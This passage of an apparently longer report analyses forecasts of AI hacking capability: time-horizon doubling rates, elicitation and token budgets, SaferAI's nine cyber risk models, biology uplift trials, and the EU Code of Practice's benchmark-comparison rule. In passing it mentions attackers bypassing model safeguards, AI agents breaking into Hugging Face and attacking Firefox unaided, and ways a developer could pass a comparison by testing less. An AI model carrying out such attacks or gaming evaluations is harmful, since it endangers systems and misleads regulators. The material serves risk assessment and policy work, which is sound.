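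Going from 6 minutes to 3.2 hours takes five doublings, in about eight months. But Lyptus's own doubling time of 5.7 months implies that the best models of mid-2025 already had a horizon of around an hour. Much of the apparent leap must therefore come from differences in tasks and set-up. Growth rates are easier to compare between studies than the horizons themselves, although they also vary:

| Study | Success threshold | Models covered | Doubling time |
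|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 50% | previous five years | about 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | not stated | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, spring 2026 | 50% | since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, spring 2026 | 50% | since 2024 | 5.7 months |

The choice of doubling time greatly affects forecasts for a model two years away. Over that time, horizons would grow 8-fold at AISI's November rate and about 34-fold at its February rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 had already been above both fitted lines in Lyptus's study, though by a smaller margin.

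Forecasts from hacking trends in this period repeatedly predicted that capabilities would arrive later than they did. Epoch AI's index, which put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of schedule, fits this pattern. This is a reason to plan for earlier dates than the trend suggests. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the studies overlap in the models they cover, and a single burst of progress would make all their forecasts too late.

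AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. METR's separate set of software tasks gave a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period. These checks made the February trend look reliable, but the next two models did not follow it, because a good fit to past models does not limit what a new training method can do.

#### When the tasks run out

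A model's horizon can be longer than any task used to measure it. AISI's longest narrow task would take an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved even the longest tasks every time, so the data can show that its horizon is long but not where its success rate starts to fall. AISI's error bars for the model therefore extend far upwards.

The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, and it had few timings for the longest tasks. If a task labelled as 12 hours took people only 6, any horizon based on it would be too long and would overstate the model's ability.

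*The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR in excluding models with horizons above 16 hours from its trend line. This keeps unreliable numbers out of the fit, but it also means the strongest models don't affect the line that people use to predict their successors.

### What a larger token budget does

Lyptus gave each model 2 million tokens per task. When it gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase should take ten months. A forecaster starting from 3.1 hours in February 2026 would have expected a 10.5-hour horizon around December, even though a model already on sale could reach it with a larger token budget.

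The token limit can also distort the trend, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. As an extreme case, suppose the horizon doubles every 5.7 months over two years with a limit of 2 million tokens. If a higher limit didn't help the oldest model at all but helped the newest as much as it helped GPT-5.3 Codex, the doubling time under the higher limit would be about 4 months. Lyptus concluded that it was probably still underestimating the rate of progress.

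AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens because the best models otherwise succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon, and because a fixed limit makes old and new models comparable. The limit is sensible for measuring a trend, but an attacker has no reason to follow it. On Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), a test of finding and patching security bugs, the leading model in early November used an average of 12.5 million tokens per task, at a cost of $3.66.

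Other parts of the set-up have similarly large effects:

| Model and test | Plainer set-up | Stronger set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 33% in a simple harness | 62.2% in the best public harness |
| Sonnet 4.5, Cybench | 55%, as TakeoverBench lists it | 76.5% with ten attempts per task |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Lyptus's tasks | 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens | 10.5 hours with 10 million tokens |

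Published scores are therefore often lower bounds on what a model can do. A model that scores 33% with the given tools and limits may do much better if someone works harder at elicitation. A trend line fitted to such scores forecasts how a future model will do in a similarly modest test, which is less than what a determined attacker will get from it. Pimpale and colleagues' low-elicitation forecast for Cybench was 27 points too low, and their high-elicitation forecast was 16 points too low.

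A score inflated by contamination or cheating does not establish a model's minimum capability. A score achieved with ten attempts is a minimum only for an attacker who can also try ten times and recognise the attempt that worked. A reader has to rule out these problems before treating a score as a minimum, and it is hard to do that from a headline number.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

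Someone without hacking scores for a model might try to estimate them from its other results. This approach works fairly well for general benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues computed the common factor from five benchmarks and used it to predict the sixth, with a typical error of 6.8 points. Predicting from the Arena rating gave an error of 8.0 points, and predicting from the release date alone gave 14.6, more than twice the error from the common factor.

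In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) predicted models' scores on agentic benchmarks, which require using tools over many steps, from results on cheap single-answer questions. A full agentic evaluation can cost thousands of dollars. They searched 19 inexpensive benchmarks for the questions whose results best tracked the agentic score, then fitted a weighted sum of those results to predict it. They tested this by leaving out each of their 14 models in turn and predicting its score with a formula fitted to the others. The predictions were off by less than 4 points on average, cost less than 1% as much as the full evaluation, and were right about which of two models was stronger about 85% of the time.

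An 85% success rate is good for a rough ranking. With 14 models there are 91 pairs, so the method would get about 14 of them wrong, presumably mostly pairs of similar ability. An error of 4 points is also too large to rank models as close as GLM-5.3 and Fable 5, which were less than a point apart on CyberGym.

In principle, the approach could help with a model like Opus 4.7, which refuses hacking tasks but answers ordinary questions about code. Nobody has shown that it would, and PACE's four target benchmarks cover programming and general assistance, not hacking. The formula also needs other models with known scores on the target benchmark. The test leaves out one model at a time, so the formula is often fitted to models both older and newer than the one it predicts. Predicting the score of a model stronger than all the others is harder, and that case matters most for attack capability.

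Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains why a common factor can predict scores well without measuring any particular skill. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so the factor that statisticians extract from benchmark results largely reflects size. Kearns proposes a statistical model that separates size from individual skills and accounts for measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard of general benchmarks, it predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than the existing method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size.

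If the common factor mostly reflects size, it will miss any changes a developer makes without making the model bigger. A prediction from size would have greatly underestimated the hacking skills of GLM-5.3, which shares its base model with the much weaker GLM-5.2. It would overestimate the skills of a model like Opus 4.7 if Anthropic's attempts to reduce them during training succeeded.

Predictions can fail within hacking too. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3 Codex found that the model did well on individual tasks but completed no scenarios in CyScenarioBench, where an attack has many dependent stages. Its performance dropped when a task required long coordination or well-timed decisions. Judging it by its 3.1-hour time horizon alone would have overstated what it could do unaided inside a company's network, an error on the side of caution.

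A score of zero is also a poor starting point for a forecast. It places the model somewhere on the flat bottom of the S-shaped curve but doesn't show whether the steep part is one model away or ten. GPT-6 Astra, released later the same year, completed nine of ten such scenarios.

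## From benchmark score to expected harm: nine cyber risk models

Even a correct forecast of a model's benchmark score leaves open how much damage attackers would do with the model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by SaferAI, is an attempt to calculate that damage from scores on two benchmarks. It models nine kinds of attack, from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a leading state stealing weapons designs. For each, it estimates the yearly economic damage worldwide without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with an AI that solves every task in both benchmarks.

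All nine models use the same formula:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

AI could increase any of the four factors, but hacking benchmarks bear most directly on the chance of success.

### Ransomware against small companies

The best-documented model concerns gangs of about ten people who attack companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million. They get in through a flaw in a public-facing application, copy the company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. They rent the ransomware from a larger criminal group for a share of the proceeds.

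Murray and colleagues first estimated the damage without AI. They started with roughly 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware and assumed that about 200 of them were gangs of this size. They then estimated that 40% of those gangs attack companies of the right size, that 40% of these both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of these get in by exploiting a flaw, which leaves about ten gangs. They estimated how often each gang attacks in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400 attempts a year, and settled on 200.

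To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they divided it into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. In their model, an attack fails if any necessary stage fails, so they estimated each stage's chance of success assuming the previous stage had succeeded, then multiplied the chances together. Nine stages with chances between 50% and 90% give an overall chance of 6.4%.

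Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would therefore succeed 128 times a year in total. Each success does about $0.8 million in damage, mostly the cost of getting the victim's systems running again, so the yearly damage comes to about $102 million.

#### Adding the benchmark score

An expert can't easily say what a score of 55% on Cybench means for a ransomware gang, so the researchers asked about particular tasks instead. For each task, experts estimated how many gangs there would be, and how often they would break in, if an AI could solve that task and every easier one. Questions about the early stages of the attack used tasks from BountyBench, a set of real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Questions about encryption, movement between machines and damage used tasks from Cybench.

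The researchers then decided which task matched the best AI of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 of the 37 Cybench tasks it attempted. The researchers assumed it would have failed the other five, which gave it a score of 48%, and treated it as able to solve the easiest 48% of tasks.

The conversion for BountyBench was rougher. OpenAI's o3 had found five flaws, which the researchers' difficulty ranking placed 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated o3 as able to find the 14 easiest flaws. It had found only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

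The table compares the starting values with the most likely values from experts simulated by a language model. It leaves out four stages that changed little.

| Factor | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
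| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Recovery cost per attack | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

#### Combining the answers

Each expert gave a best guess and a range for every factor. The researchers combined these estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks an expert at random, draws a random value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this 100,000 times, and the spread of the results represents the uncertainty about the total.

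With the best AI of October 2025, the most common result was about $103 million a year, and 90% of the results fell between $9 million and $1.7 billion. With an AI that solves both benchmarks, the most common result was $196 million a year, and 90% fell between $30 million and $2.9 billion. The uncertainty in each estimate is much larger than the difference between the two estimates.

The $103 million is not comparable to the $102 million for a world without AI, so their closeness doesn't mean that AI made no difference. The $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution. Multiplying the best guesses for the AI cases gives about $260 million and $590 million. Murray and colleagues consider such products statistically unsound because they ignore the ranges, so these figures are only a rough guide. They do show how small increases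 compound, since the total grows almost sixfold even though no factor in the table rises by more than about 80%.

The best AI of October 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine models. It reduced the estimate in the other two, which cover ransomware against large companies and espionage by a top state. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

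Part of the reduction has nothing to do with hacking. To turn a range into an average for quantities such as the number of gangs, the researchers used this formula:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the number of gangs is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 40, which gives an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the best guess but narrows the range to between 7 and 13, the average drops to 10 and the estimated harm falls by about a quarter. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed ranges in this way.

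### Human and simulated experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one model, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part in a Delphi study, in which experts make separate estimates, discuss their reasons and then revise their figures. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty, or 50 values per round.

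For all nine risk models, the researchers also used five simulated experts, which were instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as different kinds of specialist, such as a malware analyst or a network defender. One human expert checked their answers for implausible values.

The simulated experts' estimates of the chance that a stage succeeds were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. These errors also multiply, so if the figures for gangs, attempts and damage were each 70% lower, their product would be about 37 times lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

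If the human estimates are right, the simulated experts' figures are optimistic, and so are the results for the eight models that rely on simulated experts alone. But nobody knows the true values, so the human estimates could be wrong instead.

The human experts disagreed most about quantities, and they disagreed more as the tasks got harder. Some doubted that AI would produce many new gangs, because newcomers need money and criminal contacts more than skill. LockBit, once the most active ransomware group, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone using old, freely available ransomware code. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be any better at persuading a victim to pay.

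Some of the estimates looked careless. One expert apparently ignored the starting value and gave an estimate a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should be less sure of it, but for some of the nine, distance from the other estimates was almost unrelated to confidence.

The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They consider comparisons more useful, such as which stages of an attack AI helps with most. They published the numbers so that critics can dispute specific ones.

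The benchmark half of the calculation was soon outdated. Opus 4.6 saturated Cybench in February 2026, so it reached the hypothetical top level for the factors tied to that benchmark within about two months. The risk models have no higher level, so they would give Mythos Preview the same values as Opus 4.6 for those factors, even though Mythos Preview is far better at building exploits.

### Is a solved task evidence of harm?

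In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, which appeared months before the nine models, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) objected to papers that present a solved hacking task as direct evidence of risk. Risk also depends on how often attackers use an ability and how much harm follows. A benchmark measures how reliably a model does something an attacker might do, but not whether attackers would choose to do it.

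According to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, attackers are more likely to adopt an AI tool if it saves them money, lets them attack more victims at once, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. The harm is greater if the tool attracts dangerous groups, makes new kinds of attack possible or lets many more people attack.

Their main example is phishing, where criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT, which can write fluent emails, had come out in November 2022. An industry group saw a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. If losing free domains reduced phishing more than language models increased it, the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what had been limiting the criminals.

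Scammers may not want fluent writing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a benchmark that tests how convincing a model's emails are would measure the wrong skill.

The phishing figures are weak evidence about later models, though. They cover the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt it. Crime reports also rarely reveal whether a person or a model wrote an email. A model that only writes emails does one small part of an attack, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face did nearly all of the work.

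#### The modellers' answer

Murray and colleagues, who include Swanda, largely agree with the criticism. They cite the earlier paper when they argue that capability thresholds are a poor substitute for measuring risk. Their formula adds the frequency and impact that Lukošiūtė and Swanda found missing, using the number of attackers and attempts for frequency and the damage per attack for impact.

This only partly answers the objection, because the experts still had to infer the added factors from benchmark tasks. For instance, the model makes ransom size depend on Cybench, on the grounds that Cybench includes cryptography tasks and good encryption may strengthen a gang's bargaining position. But Murray and colleagues write that ransom size is probably not closely related to either benchmark. In such cases, the result depends mostly on the experts' general views about crime and very little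 on the benchmark.

They defend using judgement on practical grounds. There are no data linking a benchmark score to the number of attackers or the size of a ransom. Trials that compare attackers with and without AI would be better, but they are expensive, and nobody can run one on a state's best hackers attacking real espionage targets. Trials also cannot measure models that do not exist yet, whereas an expert can at least estimate what would follow if a model solved a harder task.

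Two other simplifications raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can get around any safeguards, so they estimate harm from the AI's full capability. They justify this by pointing to successful attempts to bypass safeguards. They also leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response, arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. These two choices may partly offset the simulated experts' low figures.

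### Asking what gets cheaper

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a measure that lies between a test score and an estimate of harm. They examine which stages of an attack take less time, effort or knowledge when the attacker uses AI. They argue that many sophisticated attacks have required so much of these that only well-funded groups could carry them out.

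Rodriguez and colleagues studied over 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of real break-ins, and identified seven typical kinds of attack. For each kind, they used incident data and expert interviews to find the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time or skill. Tests of a model should then concentrate on those stages and measure how much time or skill the model saves. They compare this to measuring inflation by tracking the prices of a basket of goods, with the typical attacks as the basket.

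In a hypothetical example, an attack takes 20 days of work, including 12 to find a flaw and one to write emails. An AI that halves the time needed to find the flaw saves six days, while one that writes the emails instantly saves only one, however well it scores on a writing benchmark.

Their own benchmark had 50 unpublished challenges, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11, including 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. They concluded that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them work at larger scale, without giving them fundamentally new abilities. They also found that existing tests didn't cover stages such as researching a target, avoiding detection and keeping access to a machine well enough. AISI's cyber ranges have part of the same gap, since they have no active defenders.

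The effort an attack takes is easier to measure than worldwide damage, but reducing it leads to more attacks only if effort was the limit. In the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues estimate that an average attempt takes a gang 4.25 days of one person's work. If AI halved that, the same gang could make twice as many attempts. Yet the simulated experts' most likely figure for the number of attempts rose by only 8% with the best AI of October 2025 and 25% with one that solves both benchmarks. The reasons they gave were that more attempts would attract the police and require more infrastructure. Some of the human experts also wondered whether gangs would want to take the extra risk.

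### A laboratory test from biology

Biologists have tested the step from benchmark scores to real-world success more directly. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems, the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) then gave beginners hours to work on biology problems at a computer. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible.

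*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of the question in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

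The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, so there was no sign that AI helped.

The secondary results were more favourable to AI. People who used it did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and those with AI finished about six days earlier. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four of the tasks. After seeing the results, the researchers chose a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that people were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

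#### Why the benchmarks misled

The age of the models cannot explain the contrast with the computer-based study, because both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Refusals cannot easily explain it either, because Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

They suggest that experts write well-formed questions for benchmarks, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants also had to learn manual and visual skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Using AI more did not predict greater success at growing cells.

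Poor elicitation probably contributed too. Even in the computer-based study, the models alone often did better than beginners using them. In the laboratory, 40% of participants with AI never showed it a picture of their work. More skilled users might have got better results from the same models.

#### How much the null result means

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Given the pooled estimate, a very large benefit is unlikely for these models and users, but a moderate one is possible.

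The models were more than a year old by late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Hong and colleagues note that later tools specialised in biology make fewer of the sequence errors that held participants back, and they warn against treating the trial as a worst case. However, they supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they made some tasks easier than the real ones.

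The trial also tested the kind of expert forecast that the nine cyber models depend on. In a companion survey, subject specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of beginners would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated how many would succeed and probably also how much AI would help. This is a reason to doubt the human experts' high estimates for ransomware, but a weak one, because it comes from one trial in another field. Forecasters had underestimated Cybench scores, so people can underestimate how fast scores will rise and still overestimate the practical effect of a given score.

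The comparison with hacking works best for beginners who ask a chatbot for advice. They too may miss a wrong answer or fail to ask the right question. It works less well for agents, because an agent can carry out the attack itself. GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox without human help, so a user's inexperience could not have limited it at that stage.

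## The EU Code of Practice: when benchmark scores may replace fuller testing

Regulators also have to decide how much testing a new model needs before it goes on sale. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", which include large-scale cyberattacks. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, offers one way to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets a developer skip some tests if evidence that includes benchmark scores shows that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

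The rule allows a developer to rely partly on inference even though it has the model and could test it fully. Most people in the earlier cases inferred a model's abilities because they could not test it. The rule applies to each risk separately, so a model can qualify for reduced testing on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

### The conditions

The earlier model, called the safe reference model, must meet three conditions:

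1. It went on the market before 10 July 2025, or it went through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules, has received the report.
2. The developer of the new model knows enough about the reference model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies, conditions of use and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

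The Code presumes that a developer has sufficient knowledge of its own models. It presumes the same for another company's model if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. A competitor's published benchmark scores fall far short of that requirement.

The new model must meet three further conditions:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
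2. It does not outscore the reference model on any of the relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, which must be at least state-of-the-art, by more than a "negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. There is no known difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable ground to believe the risk is materially higher.

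The developer must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The benchmark runs must meet the Code's evaluation standards, including elicitation at least as good as a likely attacker's, so a low score from a poor harness should not count.

### What the developer may skip

| Duty | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
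|---|---|
| Tests by independent outside evaluators before release | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
| Updating the risk report every six months, for a developer's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publishing a summary of the risk report | Not required |
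| The developer's own evaluations | Still required |
| A report to the AI Office that justifies the comparison | Still required |

Benchmark scores can replace tests by outsiders, but the Code does not explicitly exempt developers from running their own. However, developers need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

Some readers interpret the rule more broadly. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers' policies, allows "lighter-touch evaluations" for such models, though METR warns that the template may not fully follow the Code. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), SaferAI's founder, Campos, gives the example of a company that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the two weaker models, it will have very little left to do for them.

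### Why allow it

Full evaluations are slow and expensive. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most of them, and they also require staff and computing power. Evaluators may need a version of the model without safeguards, and each additional copy or account is a security risk. If the strongest model in a family has passed, repeating the evaluations for a weaker one with the same safeguards will probably reveal little.

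The EU law principle of proportionality supports this reasoning. It requires a measure to serve its aim, be no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and not impose burdens that clearly outweigh its benefits. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply the principle to AI tests in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. They suggest starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive, saturated or worrying. Several of them work at the AI Office but were writing in a personal capacity.

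For hacking, the lightweight test could be HonestCyberEval, which shows a model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success is only weak evidence of danger. The next tests would be BountyBench and then CyberGym.

The stepwise approach requires a harder test when two models both do very well on an easy one. The Code's benchmark condition, taken alone, has no such requirement, so equal scores satisfy it however high they are.

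A benchmark can also quickly stop being suitable. In February 2026, Mougan and colleagues rated CyberGym the most sensitive of the three tests. Less than seven weeks later, Mythos Preview scored close to CyberGym's ceiling.

Skipping outside tests also has a drawback. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that giving outside evaluators more access reduces both undetected dangerous capabilities and false alarms.

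### Two models that tie

Suppose a developer already sells model A, which has passed a full assessment, and wants to release model B as similarly safe. The scores are invented:

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test on known flaws | 100 | 96% | 96% |
| Building working exploits | 50 | 20% | 32% |

B meets the benchmark condition if the developer compares only the quick test, but fails it if the developer compares both tests and allows no margin, because *all* of B's scores have to be lower than or equal to A's. The tie on the quick test is weak evidence that B is no more capable than A. Even if B's true success rate on that test were 98% and A's 96%, B would tie or do worse about a quarter of the time.

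Real models have tied like this. METR's template lists Cybench as a possible cyber test. A developer that used only Anthropic's version of Cybench would have seen Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview get equal scores, despite the large gap in their ability to build exploits.

#### The margin of error

Samwald and colleagues do not define "light-weight" or give a figure for "negligible". One could call B's lead negligible, and let B pass, if it might be due to chance. With 50 tasks, the 95% margin of error for the difference between these two exploit scores is about 17 points, so B passes with its 12-point lead. With 200 tasks and the same percentages, the margin is about 8.5 points, so B fails. Under this reading, a developer could make a pass more likely by running a smaller test.

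The word "negligible" counts against this reading, since 17 points is a large difference. The required safety margin counts against it even more. If the developer set that margin at 5 points, B would have to score at most 15% on the exploit test and at most 91% on the quick one, and B would exceed both limits.

Some margin for higher scores is necessary, though. If two models are equally capable, the new one has a roughly even chance of scoring higher on any given benchmark. Across ten independent benchmarks, the chance that it never scores higher is about one in a thousand. Without a margin, a developer that ran more benchmarks would be more likely to fail, which would discourage thorough testing.

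Contamination usually makes an estimate conservative. But if it inflates the score of the reference model, A, it raises the limit that B has to stay under, which makes the conclusion about B too optimistic.

### What else could catch the mistake

The developer's own evaluations are the best protection in this example. They must be at least state-of-the-art and include open-ended testing, so they should include a test as hard as the exploit benchmark. Once the developer knows that B scored 32% and A scored 20%, it has reasonable grounds to believe that B is more dangerous, even if it left that benchmark out of the comparison, so B would fail the third condition.

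The wording of the benchmark condition also helps, because a test on which both models score 96% is hard to call state-of-the-art for measuring differences between them. But the word "light-weight" favours quick tests, and the hardest exploit tests take hours per attempt.

The third condition can catch differences that no benchmark shows, because the developer knows how it trained B. If it used the same base model as for A but added training in hacking, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, that is a known difference. Weaker safeguards and a decision to publish the weights are also known differences. The Code compares single versions of models, so Mythos 5 and the related but more heavily filtered Fable 5 would not automatically count as equally safe.

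The first condition would apply if, for example, B could take over a network unaided while A could only help a human attacker. The developer would probably notice this only by running a long test such as a cyber range.

The AI Office might also notice a mistake, because the developer's report must explain how both models meet their conditions and include all relevant results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. However, the report is due only by the time the model goes on sale, and the Office can allow a further 15 business days if it receives an interim report. The Office may therefore discover a mistake after customers have the model.

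All these checks depend heavily on what the developer looked for, because a difference is "known" only if someone has investigated it. Outside evaluators might have tested for something else, but the rule removes the duty to involve them, both before and after release.

If A later turns out to be unsafe as a reference, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped for B. This clause does not require the developer to withdraw B in the meantime.

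Small increases could also add up. The Code does not make clear whether a model that qualified through the rule can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, and each new model scores 2 points more than the last, the fifth successor would score 10 points higher than the model that outsiders originally tested.

#### A similar rule for stolen models

Another comparison rule in the Code exempts a model from the commitment to protect it against theft if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model. This is probably because a thief would gain little from a model weaker than one anyone can download.

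This rule specifies no benchmarks or margin. Z.ai reports that Opus 4.8 scored below GLM-5.3 on all three cyber benchmarks. Those scores would not be enough for an exemption, because the rule covers capabilities in general, but they show that even a strong closed model can fall behind an open one within months. Overestimating the open model would be the more dangerous mistake, because it could leave a more capable closed model poorly protected.

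### Use so far

No developer is publicly known to have invoked the "similarly safe or safer" rule by name. Google, which has signed the Code, has used similar reasoning under its own safety framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on Gemini 3 Pro's risk evaluation because Flash is less capable, and Pro had not reached any of the framework's critical capability levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* makes a similar comparison with the previous model, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

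The lack of public cases is weak evidence that developers don't use the rule. Developers send the justification to the AI Office, and the rule exempts them from publishing a summary of the report.

Published criticism of the rule is also hard to find. Campos called the rule "pretty broad ranging", but did so in a talk that praised the Code as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points to a different gap. Developers need outside evaluations only if they can find qualified evaluators, and there are few. The lack of an outside evaluation therefore doesn't show that a developer used the similarity rule.

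#### Who has signed

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the full Code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the 21 may never need that chapter, since its chairs wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have models advanced enough to require it.

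Meta has not signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either. The Act still applies to models these companies offer in the EU, but they have to show compliance another way.

#### What enforcement adds

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's availability, and the fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

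The Office can therefore check an inference with a direct test. In the invented example, it could run the exploit benchmark on A and B itself, with more tasks and better elicitation. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before enforcement began, so the Office will have to choose its cases carefully.

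The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that some requests asked about independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release, two of the areas where the rule reduces a developer's duties. The Commission has not named the companies that received those requests.
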